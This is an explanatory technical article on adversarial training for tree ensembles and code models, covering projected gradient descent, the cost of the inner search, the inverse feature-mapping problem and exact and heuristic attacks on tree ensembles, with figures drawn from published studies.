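# Adversarial training for non-differentiable models and discrete inputs such as source code

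## Adversarial training and what it costs

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model robust against inputs altered to fool it. During training, a search procedure looks for changes to the training examples that cause the model to make errors, and the model then learns from the altered examples. Researchers developed the method mainly on neural networks that classify images, where calculus allows the search to run with fairly little computation. This shortcut is unavailable for models such as decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, and for inputs such as computer programs, which consist of separate symbols that can't be changed by a small amount. The search then becomes the most computationally demanding part of training, and much of the research in this area is about how to train with less searching.

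*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) demonstrates such an alteration on a short Java function that sorts an array of integers. Given the original function, code2vec, a neural network that predicts a function's name from its body, correctly predicts `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When one variable is renamed from `array` to `ttypes`, the function still sorts, but code2vec predicts `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. When the original names are kept and an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` is declared at the end of the function, code2vec predicts `escape` with a probability of 100%. The researchers used the network's gradients to choose both names from its vocabulary.

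Large language models still have this weakness to some degree. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) had models predict the output of short Python programs, then replaced the identifiers with names drawn at random from popular Python projects. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, fell from 99.24% to about 76.4%, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell only to 98.37%. Both companies have since released newer models, but the renaming was random, and a deliberate search would presumably have lowered accuracy further.

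An *adversarial example* is an input, like the renamed function, that someone has altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong. The limits are necessary because anyone can change a classifier's answer by giving it a different input. The *perturbation set* of an input contains all the altered versions the attacker may use. For a program, it might be every version with different variable names, and for a photograph, every image whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount. An *attack* is a procedure that searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example.

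*Clean accuracy* is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. Checking every alteration is rarely feasible, so researchers usually run an attack and report the model's accuracy under that attack. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, the same image classifier had 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

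The same results can be reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of inputs on which the attack makes the model fail. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, include only inputs that the model got right before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes are not counted as successful attacks. The classifier just described had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean inputs and 45.8% under the twenty-step attack, so the attack's success rate was 1 − 45.8/87.3, or about 48%.

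### The objective

Ordinary training looks for the model weights that make the average loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the worst loss that the attacker could cause. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

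Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for an alteration, S for the set of allowed alterations and L for the loss. For each training example, the *inner search* looks for the allowed alteration that raises the loss most. Training adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible.

Nobody can add a δ to a program, so the notation needs a small change there. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, write q(x) for the program that results from applying a sequence q of k transformations to x, such as renaming a parameter or inserting a print statement. The inner search then runs over all such sequences:

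$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{q \in Q^k} L(w,\, q(x),\, y)\right]$$

The min-max form is appealing because it amounts to a guarantee. If the loss is small under the worst allowed alteration, no allowed alteration fools the model. This guarantee depends on the inner search finding the worst alteration. If the search misses it, the computed loss is too low, and training minimises the wrong quantity.

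Once the search has found an alteration, adversarial training updates the weights by taking an ordinary training step on the altered example. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, under which, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst alteration gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Their networks do not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions, and their search finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

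### Projected gradient descent

The standard inner search for images is projected gradient descent (PGD), a slightly odd name for a procedure that climbs the loss. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8, and took seven steps of size 2. The search goes as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
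2. Run the network on the altered image and compute the loss (a forward pass).
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss (a backward pass).
4. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Bring any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back to that limit. This is the projection.
6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

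In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, so the search may use values from 112 to 128, and the random start sets it to 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 127. If the gradient is positive again, the second step raises it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

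Step 3 saves computation because a single backward pass gives the direction for all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

The search can still get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in the set. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around individual images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, so one run was about as good as another. They observed this on particular networks, and they acknowledge that there could be isolated points with much higher loss that following gradients would not find.

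### The cost account

The cost of a training run has two parts:

**total cost = training cost + search cost**

Updating the weights takes one forward and one backward pass per example, as in ordinary training. The inner search adds computation equal to the number of candidates it examines multiplied by the computation needed to produce and evaluate each one. In projected gradient descent, producing a candidate takes almost no computation, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives the rule of thumb that K search steps multiply the computation for training by roughly K + 1. With ten steps, training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes where ordinary training needs one of each, the count given in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026). One epoch on the 50,000 training images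 of CIFAR-10 then requires 550,000 pairs of passes, and by this count training takes about eleven times as long.

Measured times tend to be lower than the rule predicts. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, timed a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that one pass through the data with K search steps took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds. With ten steps, a pass took 32.3 seconds, six times as long as in ordinary training. A search step took half as long as a training step, probably because it updates no weights. Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step search, a factor of 6.9 where the rule predicts 8. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports smaller factors, from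 5.8 on CIFAR-10 (3.25 minutes against 18.73) down to 3.6 on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. The number of passes is therefore best treated as a measure of computation, since running time also depends on the hardware and the code.

Adversarial training of language models requires a lot of computation for the same two reasons. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, attribute it to updating very many weights and running the full model repeatedly to generate attacks. They studied a version that alters the model's internal vectors instead of its text, which makes the search for attacks easier, but eight gradient steps still took about two-thirds of the computation.

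On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured 92.94% accuracy on clean images after ordinary training and 79.37% after adversarial training with a ten-step search, a loss of nearly 14 points. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, rose from 0% to 46.15%, so the adversarially trained model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

Even when gradients are available, adversarial training takes so much computation that researchers looked for ways to reduce it. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass used to update the weights can also give the gradient for the pixels. They trained on each batch of images several times in a row, updating the weights and pixels together. Training took 785 minutes, and the model reached 46.3% accuracy under a twenty-step attack with ten restarts, compared with 45.5% for the model that took 5,418 minutes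 to train.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, reduced the search for adversarial examples to a single gradient step from a random starting point. Their model trained in 12 minutes and kept 46.06% accuracy under a strong attack. A seven-step search with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. When they started the single step from the original image instead, the model had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy.

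They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to withstand the weak attack it trains on but not stronger ones. The random start does not always prevent this. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues found that a model trained with the randomised single step classified 86.96% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 1.03% under AutoAttack. The model would have seemed very robust if tested only with the attack used in training.

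Johnson and Rim skip the inner search and instead penalise the network for responding strongly to changes along directions that they compute from its internal activations. This takes about as much computation as 2.8 search steps. For very small perturbations of MNIST digits, the result matches training with forty steps, but at the largest perturbation budget in their main comparison it keeps 60.33% accuracy, compared with 76.03% for forty-step training. The calculation relies on the layered structure of a neural network, so it cannot replace the search when the model is built from trees.

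### Offline and online augmentation

Developers can also save time by running the search less often. In *offline augmentation*, the developer attacks a trained model once, adds the adversarial examples to the training data and retrains. In *online augmentation*, the search is repeated throughout training against the current weights. Mądry-style training is fully online, since it runs a new search for each image every time the image comes up. If one search takes time s and training makes E passes over N examples, the searches take N × s in total offline and E × N × s online. However, the offline examples fooled the old weights, and the retrained model may have different weak points.

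Many methods fall in between. Howe and colleagues train language models in rounds, with new adversarial examples for each round. Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search into two stages. Before training, they apply the transformations to every program but leave holes where names should go, which produces *program sketches*. During training, they use gradients to fill the holes, so the slow work on program structure happens only once and only the names are updated as the model changes.

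### Trees, ensembles and programs

A decision tree passes an input from its root to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each node along the way compares one feature with a threshold (is the file larger than 300 kilobytes?) and sends the input left or right. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the usual algorithms build such a tree from the root down. At each node, the algorithm scores the possible splits by how well they separate the classes, keeps the best one and repeats the process on the two resulting groups. Common scores are information gain, the drop in uncertainty about the class, and Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a node belong to different classes. The procedure is greedy, in that it never revises an earlier split.

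Single trees are rarely accurate enough, so practitioners combine many into a *tree ensemble*. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the data, with a random choice of features at each split, and averages the results or takes a vote. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another, each fitted to reduce the error left by the sum of the earlier trees. This gradient is taken with respect to the model's predictions, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the input. Chen and colleagues note that XGBoost, a widely used program for boosting, featured in 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Their own digit classifiers had 200 trees of depth 8, so each tree could have up to 256 leaves, and attacks fooled the conventionally trained one with changes that look like faint noise.

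A program goes through more steps before it reaches a neural network. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, the smallest meaningful pieces, so `if (x > 0) y = false` becomes `if`, `(`, `x`, `>` and so on. Many models split names further, such as `indexOfTarget` into `index`, `of` and `target`. A parser can also arrange the program as an *abstract syntax tree*, whose interior nodes stand for constructs such as conditionals and loops and whose leaves hold names and constants. In this example, the conditional is the root, the comparison of `x` and `0` is on one branch, and the assignment of `false` to `y` is on the other. Tools that rewrite programs work on this tree, where they can turn `x > 0` into `0 < x` by swapping two branches and reversing the operator. Neural networks usually take the tokens, or a sample of paths from one leaf to another, so a search that rewrites programs during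 training has to keep converting between the tree and the network's input.

Tokens are still symbols, but a network computes with numbers, so each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of learned numbers, called its *embedding*. Looking up a row is the same as multiplying the table by a *one-hot* vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Networks that read executable files can treat bytes the same way. Everything from the embedding onwards is continuous and has gradients, but a small step away from the embedding of `array` generally produces a vector that isn't the embedding of any token.

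## Models without gradients and inputs without small steps

Projected gradient descent requires a model with a useful gradient and an input that stays valid after a small step along that gradient. Decision trees don't have useful gradients, and programs don't stay valid after such a step. Both problems are called "non-differentiable", but solving one doesn't solve the other. A neural network that takes code as input has only the second problem, and a decision tree that takes measurements may have only the first.

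### Step functions

Suppose a tree's only test of file size is whether the file is larger than 300 kilobytes. A file of 310 kilobytes gets the same prediction if it shrinks by 1 kilobyte or by 9, and may get a different one if it shrinks by 10. The tree's output is a step function, so its gradient is zero between thresholds and doesn't exist at the jumps. An ensemble adds many such functions together, which makes the steps smaller and more numerous, but the sum is still flat almost everywhere. The backward pass that guides the search on images would return zero for every feature, so the search would stay where it started.

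An attacker can try to estimate the slope of the loss by changing one feature slightly and measuring the loss again. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tried this on an XGBoost model that recognises phishing addresses from 48 features. They averaged the model's accuracy over perturbation sizes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under the slope-estimating attack the average was 0.980, compared with 0.981 on unaltered inputs, so a test using only estimated gradients would have made the model look almost perfectly robust. A random search that keeps any change that raises the loss brought the average down to 0.362. It had a budget of 150 queries, while the slope-estimating attack made 980 at every perturbation size. Giving the slope-estimating attack ten times as many steps did not improve it.

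A neural network can learn from new adversarial examples at every weight update, but a tree keeps its existing splits. If new adversarial examples make an early split a bad one, the developer has to regrow the tree.

Boosted trees can be trained adversarially because boosting adds one tree at a time, which allows a new attack before each addition. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) trained a boosted model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked the current model in each of 1,000 rounds. Each round produced one altered copy of all 11,876 training images, and the next tree was trained on the originals and the copies together. Training used more than 11 million adversarial examples in total, but no single tree was trained on more than 24,000 images. Earlier trees stay unchanged, so later ones can only compensate for their mistakes.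 A random forest has no such rounds because each of its trees is grown independently. The alternative is to account for the attacker when choosing each split, but *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that exact versions of this can take too much computation to be feasible.

### Separate symbols

A neural network that reads code has gradients as far back as its embeddings, but they are difficult to use for choosing a different token.

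One-hot inputs are a good test of where the difficulty lies, because they seem to remove it. If v is the one-hot vector for a position in the program, the network multiplies v by the embedding table, and multiplication is differentiable. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, and e<sub>j</sub> the embedding of token j. The gradient for coordinate j of v is then the product e<sub>j</sub> · g, so one backward pass gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use these scores to fill the holes in their program sketches. They put a placeholder token in the hole, take a step of size η and choose the token with the largest coordinate:

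$$v' = v + \eta\,\nabla_v L, \qquad r = \arg\max_j v'_j$$

The placeholder's coordinate starts at 1 and all the others start at 0. Suppose the gradient is 0.4 for the placeholder and 0.9 for the name `ttypes`. With a step size η of 1, the coordinates become 1.4 and 0.9, and the placeholder stays. With a step size of 3, they become 2.2 and 2.7, and `ttypes` replaces it. In general, token j can overtake the placeholder only if its gradient exceeds the placeholder's by more than 1/η, so a small enough step never changes the symbol. A large step can change it, but the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point, and the rise it predicts for a distant embedding may not occur. The search therefore has to run the network on the new program to check whether the loss rises.

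Although the model is differentiable even with one-hot inputs, the set of allowed inputs is still discrete. The gradient is useful for ranking candidates, but it can't replace the search.

The replacement token must also leave the program working. In `if (x > 0) y = false`, a closing bracket might score highest as the replacement for `>`, which would break the syntax. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoid this by placing the holes (the positions to be filled) where names go and requiring `x` and `y` to receive different names. Larger changes, such as wrapping a block in error handling, have no gradient. An external tool makes them on the syntax tree, and the search has to try them one by one.

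### Four cases

A model can lack gradients and also take inputs that can't be changed in small steps. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked two systems that identify which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ file. A random forest used measurements of the file's vocabulary and syntax tree, and a recurrent neural network used measurements of its vocabulary. The attack rewrites the program using only the scores the model returns, so it didn't use gradients even for the network, which has them. It misled the forest in 99.2% of cases and the network in 99.1%.

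| Model and input | Useful gradient? | Small changes valid? | What the inner search can do | How the model takes in new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network on images | Yes | Yes | Follow the gradient | Small weight updates |
| Trees on numeric data | No | Usually | Move features across thresholds, or try changes at random | Grow the trees again, or add trees |
| Neural network on code | Yes, at the embeddings | No | Rank tokens by gradient, then test real programs | Small weight updates |
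| Trees on features extracted from programs | No | No | Rewrite the program, extract the features again and compare scores | Grow the trees again, or add trees |

The second row includes the word "usually" because numeric features can't always be changed independently. Kantchelian and colleagues chose digit images partly because each pixel can vary independently. Records of network traffic are also numeric, but Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the number of packets limits the number of bytes. An attack that changes these two columns separately may produce a record that no real traffic could generate. Rajhans and Khawarev don't check for this in their attacks, so the 0.362 is the accuracy against an attacker who can change the columns freely.

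Smoothed trees fall between the first two rows. One can replace the hard question "is the size x above 300?" with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{x-300}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The input now goes partly down both branches, and T sets how gradually the weight shifts from one to the other. For a file of 310 kilobytes and T = 10, the right branch gets a weight of 0.73, and the slope is about 0.02 per kilobyte. With T = 1, the weight is 0.99995, almost the same as in the original tree, but the slope falls to about 0.00005, so the curve is nearly flat again. Enough smoothing to provide a usable gradient therefore also makes the model noticeably different from the original. In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) note that differentiable stand-ins for feature extraction likewise help only if they closely resemble the original.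 An attacker who uses a smoothed copy must therefore check every result on the real trees.

If the developer deploys the smoothed model itself, the first obstacle disappears, because the model has a gradient and training can adjust its thresholds in small steps. But if its inputs are features extracted from programs, the gradient is defined only with respect to those features, not the programs themselves.

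### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Many software classifiers receive a list of numbers rather than the program itself. A separate piece of code, the feature extractor, computes these numbers, such as how often each kind of loop occurs or whether the program requests camera access. Write φ for the extractor, z for the program and x = φ(z) for its features. If an attacker finds a change δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ, the attacker still needs a working program z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, which may be impossible to construct. Finding such a program is called the *inverse feature-mapping problem*.

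Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, trace this difficulty to two properties of φ, which maps programs to features. It is not invertible, so a list of features doesn't determine a program, and some lists match no program. It is also not differentiable, so the gradient can't pass back through it. Non-invertibility would be harmless if φ were differentiable. An image network also discards information on the way to its inner layers, but the gradient still reaches the pixels because those layers are differentiable.

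An attacker who knows which feature to change can rarely change it alone. To make an Android app appear to use a certain system function, the attacker adds a call to it, but the call needs valid parameters and imported libraries, which alter other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these *side-effect features* and write the result as x + δ + η, where η (no longer a step size) is the unplanned part. Since η doesn't follow the gradient, it can push the prediction either way. Small edits can have large side effects. Most of the attacks by Quiring and colleagues changed fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74, yet the majority of those that fooled the random forest altered about half of its features, partly because the extractor weights its counts so that a single edit changes many numbers.

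How much this hinders an attacker depends on the features. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments on Android malware in which side effects did not notably weaken the attacks. Its features record whether an app contains certain components, and an attacker can add many of these separately. Eykholt and colleagues had more trouble with a neural network that reads 20 numbers computed from a website's domain name and decides whether malware generated the name. When they edited the name directly to raise the loss, their most thorough search succeeded on 85% of names and took 0.36 seconds for each. When they instead used projected gradient descent to find a target list of features and edited the name to approach it, success fell to 56% and the time rose to 22.8 seconds. They think some of the targets were impossible to reach. All 20 numbers come from one short string, so they can't vary freely.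 The network had usable gradients, so the problem comes from the feature extractor and can arise with any model that uses its output.

The usual workaround is to change the program itself and extract the features again, as *REPLICANT* (2026) describes for malware. Each candidate then requires a run of the extractor, which can be the slowest part of the search. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) worked with a detector whose input is a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in an isolated machine. They estimated that altering and running real programs throughout adversarial training would take about seven years on their equipment, so they edited the reports instead, allowing only edits that a change to the program could have caused. Training then took 45 hours.

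### The size of the search

Suppose an attacker may rename three variables in a function and has 10,000 candidate names for each, which gives about a trillion combinations. At 1,000 programs per second, testing them all would take about 32 years for one training example, and the result would be out of date after the next weight update. For n variables, the number of combinations is roughly the vocabulary size to the power n. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of transformations is hard in general.

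Searching the trillion programs is slow because there is no gradient to follow from one program to the next, not because there are so many of them. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 whole-number values, from 8 below the original to 8 above, there are about 10<sup>3,780</sup> altered images, and seven gradient steps are still enough for a good attack.

The attacker can test far fewer combinations by choosing the best name for the first variable, keeping it, and then doing the same for the second and third. This takes 30,000 tests, or 30 seconds, but it misses names that are harmful only in combination. The attacker can instead score all 30,000 replacements with one backward pass, keep the ten best names for each variable, and test the remaining 1,000 combinations in one second. This search can find harmful combinations, provided the gradient ranked each name in them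 highly.

Attacking a tree model is a search of this kind even when the data is numeric. If ten of a feature's thresholds lie within the attacker's reach, they divide its range into 11 intervals, and moving the feature within an interval can't change the prediction. Twenty such features give 11<sup>20</sup> combinations of intervals, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> boxes. The attacker has to find a box with the wrong prediction, and Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this task is also hard in the worst case.

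### Searching too little or too much

Nearly every shortcut replaces the perturbation set S with one that is easier to search. The effect on training depends on how the two sets overlap.

Fix the model's weights, and write ℓ(z) for the loss on an altered input z. Let A be a subset of S, such as all programs with one variable renamed when the attacker may rename three. Let a be the member of A with the highest loss. Since a also belongs to S, the highest loss in S is at least ℓ(a). Now let R be a larger set that contains all of S, and let s be the worst member of S. Since s also belongs to R, the highest loss in R is at least ℓ(s). Together,

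$$\max_{z\in A}\ell(z)\;\le\;\max_{z\in S}\ell(z)\;\le\;\max_{z\in R}\ell(z)$$

The inequalities hold for every training example, and so for the average that adversarial training minimises.

The left-hand inequality applies to an incomplete search of S, even if the search could have tried any input in S. The loss it returns belongs to some member of S, so it can't exceed the maximum over S. In effect, A is the set of inputs that the search visited. The one-transformation attacker in the work of Ramakrishnan and colleagues also searches a subset of the inputs a k-adversary can reach, as long as "change nothing" counts as a transformation.

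Training on the subset A can leave gaps, because a low loss on A doesn't limit the loss on the rest of S. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these gaps. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted digit model on images in which up to 28 pixels had been changed by any amount. It became the hardest of their models to fool by changing a few pixels, and its test error fell slightly, from 0.25% to 0.20%. But when changes were measured in any of three other ways, which an attacker might also use, smaller changes could fool the model than before this training.

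Training on a larger set errs on the safe side, because if the loss is low everywhere in R, it is low everywhere in S. Pierazzi and colleagues state a version of this as a theorem, in which a real program can fool the classifier only if some allowed change to its features does. Searching feature lists can also be much easier than searching programs. The guarantee holds only if R contains the features of every program the attacker can make, including the side effects of the attacker's changes. If the developer lets each feature change by up to 30% and an imported library changes one by 50%, that program lies outside R and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

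Clean accuracy may fall if R includes alterations that nobody can make, because the model has to withstand those too. Suppose a detector counts suspicious system calls, and malware has six of them while harmless programs have two. The attacker can add calls but can't remove any without breaking the malware, so altered malware has six or more, and a threshold of four classifies everything correctly. If R contains every count within five of the original, it includes malware with two calls. The model must call that malware malicious, but the training data also contains harmless programs with two calls, so no threshold can classify both correctly. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes more generally that no real alteration of a program reaches certain parts of the feature space.

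The upper bound also requires an exact search of R. Suppose S contains two programs with losses of 1 and 3, and R adds two lists of features that match no program, with losses of 2 and 5. An exact search of R returns 5, which is above the true worst case of 3. An approximate search might stop at the list with a loss of 2, which is below 3 and so is not an upper bound. An approximate search doesn't guarantee a lower bound either, since it could have stopped at 5. A calculation that provably overestimates the highest loss in R would also give an upper bound.

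A set that only partly overlaps S has the same defect, even when the search is exact. If the set contains the program with a loss of 1 and the list with a loss of 5, the search returns 5, which is too high. If it contains the list with a loss of 2 instead of the one with a loss of 5, the search returns 2, which is too low. The result is informative only if the worst point matches a real program, in which case its loss is a lower bound.

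Projected gradient descent on extracted features often combines these faults. Its search is approximate, it visits feature lists that match no program, and its limits may leave out side effects. Eykholt and colleagues measured the effect on their domain-name classifier, which had 92% accuracy on unaltered names and 19% under attack. Training on feature lists found by gradient descent changed these figures to 82% and 29%, while training on actual altered names changed them to 92% and 45%. The invalid examples therefore lowered accuracy on unaltered names and improved robustness less.

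Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that their detector kept its clean accuracy of about 99% with both gradient-based training and training on feasible edits, so a loss of clean accuracy isn't inevitable. When the attacker could make up to 1,000 edits per report, gradient-based training only reduced the attack success rate from 73.8% to 72.2%, while training on feasible edits reduced it to 0%. With up to 2,000 edits, the rate after training on feasible edits was 1.6%. For each test, they trained a new attacker from scratch against the finished detector, but it had the same set of possible edits as the attacker used in training. The 0% therefore applies only to that set, and because the attacker learns by trial and error, it could have missed a sequence of those edits that would have succeeded.

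## Finding attacks on tree ensembles and retraining on them

An attack on a tree ensemble has to find a nearby box of inputs that gets the wrong prediction. An exact search takes from milliseconds to more than an hour per input, depending on the model, and is too slow for most adversarial training. Faster searches find somewhat worse adversarial examples, and several groups have retrained ensembles on them.

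### The exact attack

Kantchelian and colleagues look for the adversarial example closest to the original input x:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

Here c is the classifier's prediction and d is a distance, such as the number of changed features or the largest change to any one feature. If the closest adversarial example is further away than the attacker can go, no allowed change fools the model.

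They rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are all linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve these. A small example, adapted from theirs, has one tree and two features, a and b. The tree first tests whether a < 2. If so, it tests whether a < 1, with a score of −2 for yes and 1 for no. If not, it tests whether b < 1, with a score of −1 for yes and 2 for no. Scores of zero or more mean the positive class. The input a = 0, b = 3 scores −2, so the attacker has to raise the score by at least 2.

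The program has a *predicate variable* for each test, equal to 1 if the altered input passes it: p<sub>0</sub> for a < 2, p<sub>1</sub> for a < 1 and p<sub>2</sub> for b < 1. It also has a *leaf variable* for each leaf, l<sub>1</sub> to l<sub>4</sub> from left to right, equal to 1 if the input ends up there. The constraints are:

- **Consistent tests:** p<sub>1</sub> ≤ p<sub>0</sub>, because any a below 1 is also below 2.
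- **One leaf per tree:** l<sub>1</sub> + l<sub>2</sub> + l<sub>3</sub> + l<sub>4</sub> = 1.
- **Leaves that match the tests:** l<sub>1</sub> + l<sub>2</sub> = p<sub>0</sub> at the root, l<sub>1</sub> ≤ p<sub>1</sub> ≤ 1 − l<sub>2</sub> at the left node and l<sub>3</sub> ≤ p<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1 − l<sub>4</sub> at the right node.
- **Wrong prediction:** −2l<sub>1</sub> + l<sub>2</sub> − l<sub>3</sub> + 2l<sub>4</sub> ≥ 0.

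The distance is also linear in these variables. The tests determine which interval each feature falls in, and the attacker would always choose the point in that interval nearest to the original value. The squared distance is therefore

$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2$$

For the original input, p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> are 1 and p<sub>2</sub> is 0, which gives a distance of 0. Raising a to 1 changes p<sub>1</sub> to 0 and gives a distance of 1, while raising a to 2 gives a distance of 4. Both changes reach a leaf with a positive score, so the solver returns the closer one, a = 1, b = 3.

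With more than one tree, each tree gets its own leaf variables, but trees that contain the same test share its predicate variable. The last constraint adds up the scores of all the trees. Developers can add constraints for features that depend on each other, such as requiring exactly one of several category indicators to equal 1. This excludes some of the impossible inputs that a search over features would otherwise return.

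### Why ensembles are hard and single trees are easy

Attacking a single tree doesn't require a solver. Each leaf is a box, and the point in it closest to the original input is easy to compute one feature at a time. The attacker does this for every leaf with the wrong prediction and keeps the closest of these points. A tree with 256 leaves needs at most 256 such calculations.

In an ensemble, the attacker has to choose one leaf from every tree. The boxes for these leaves must overlap, since a single input has to reach all of them, and the leaves' scores must add up to the wrong prediction. With 200 trees of 256 leaves each, there are about 10<sup>482</sup> combinations.

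Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete by showing that it can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all m clauses, such as "A or not B or C". They build one tree for each clause. The only path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf with the score −m, and all other leaves score 1. The total is therefore m if every clause is true, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if any clause is false. Finding an input with a positive score solves the 3-SAT problem, so no algorithm can do this quickly for every ensemble unless P = NP.

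The proof concerns the worst case, and the time an exact attack takes on real ensembles varies widely. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, timed the exact attack on boosted models. It took 13 milliseconds per input on a small breast-cancer model, 375 seconds on a model of all ten MNIST digits and 52 minutes on a model of HIGGS, a large set of particle-physics data. At 375 seconds each, attacking the 60,000 MNIST training images once would take about 260 days.

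The exact attack is still useful for measuring robustness on a small sample. Kantchelian and colleagues used 100 images of the digits 2 and 6 to compare a boosted model and a random forest with five other classifiers, including a neural network. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, but fooling them took the smallest changes under all four distances tested.

### Changing one feature at a time

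Kantchelian and colleagues' faster attack repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, until the prediction flips. A brute-force search for this change would try a value in every interval between thresholds and run the whole ensemble each time. With 1,000 trees of depth 6, there are up to 63,000 thresholds and each prediction takes 6,000 comparisons, so a single step could take about 378 million comparisons.

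They avoid this with *symbolic prediction*. The procedure sends an input down each tree and follows every branch that the input could reach by changing only one feature. At each leaf, it records which feature had to change, the values that lead there and the effect on the score. In the small tree above, it finds that a value of a from 1 up to 2 raises the score by 3, and that a value of 2 or more raises it by 4. It skips the leaf with a score of −1, which requires changing both a and b.

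Adding up these records across the trees gives the best single change. The procedure visits each node at most once, so a step on the ensemble of 1,000 trees takes at most 127,000 visits, plus some sorting.

The attack counts how many features change and ignores the size of the changes. In the small tree, it would choose a = 2 because this raises the score most, although a = 1 is closer and also changes the prediction. It can also miss pairs of changes that work only when made together. Kantchelian and colleagues give no figures for how far its results are from the optimum.

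### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues' attack starts from an input that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original input. They describe an input by its *leaf tuple*, the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. At each step, the attack compares the tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf, leaving out any that no input can reach or that would restore the correct prediction. It moves to the remaining tuple closest to the original input and stops when it can't get any closer.

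Each step takes little computation. The attack updates the score by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one, without running the other trees. It also needs to consider only the trees with a threshold that stops the current point from moving closer to the original. On a digit model with 400 trees, it examined about 368 tuples per step, roughly the work of one ordinary prediction, and stopped after about 159 steps.

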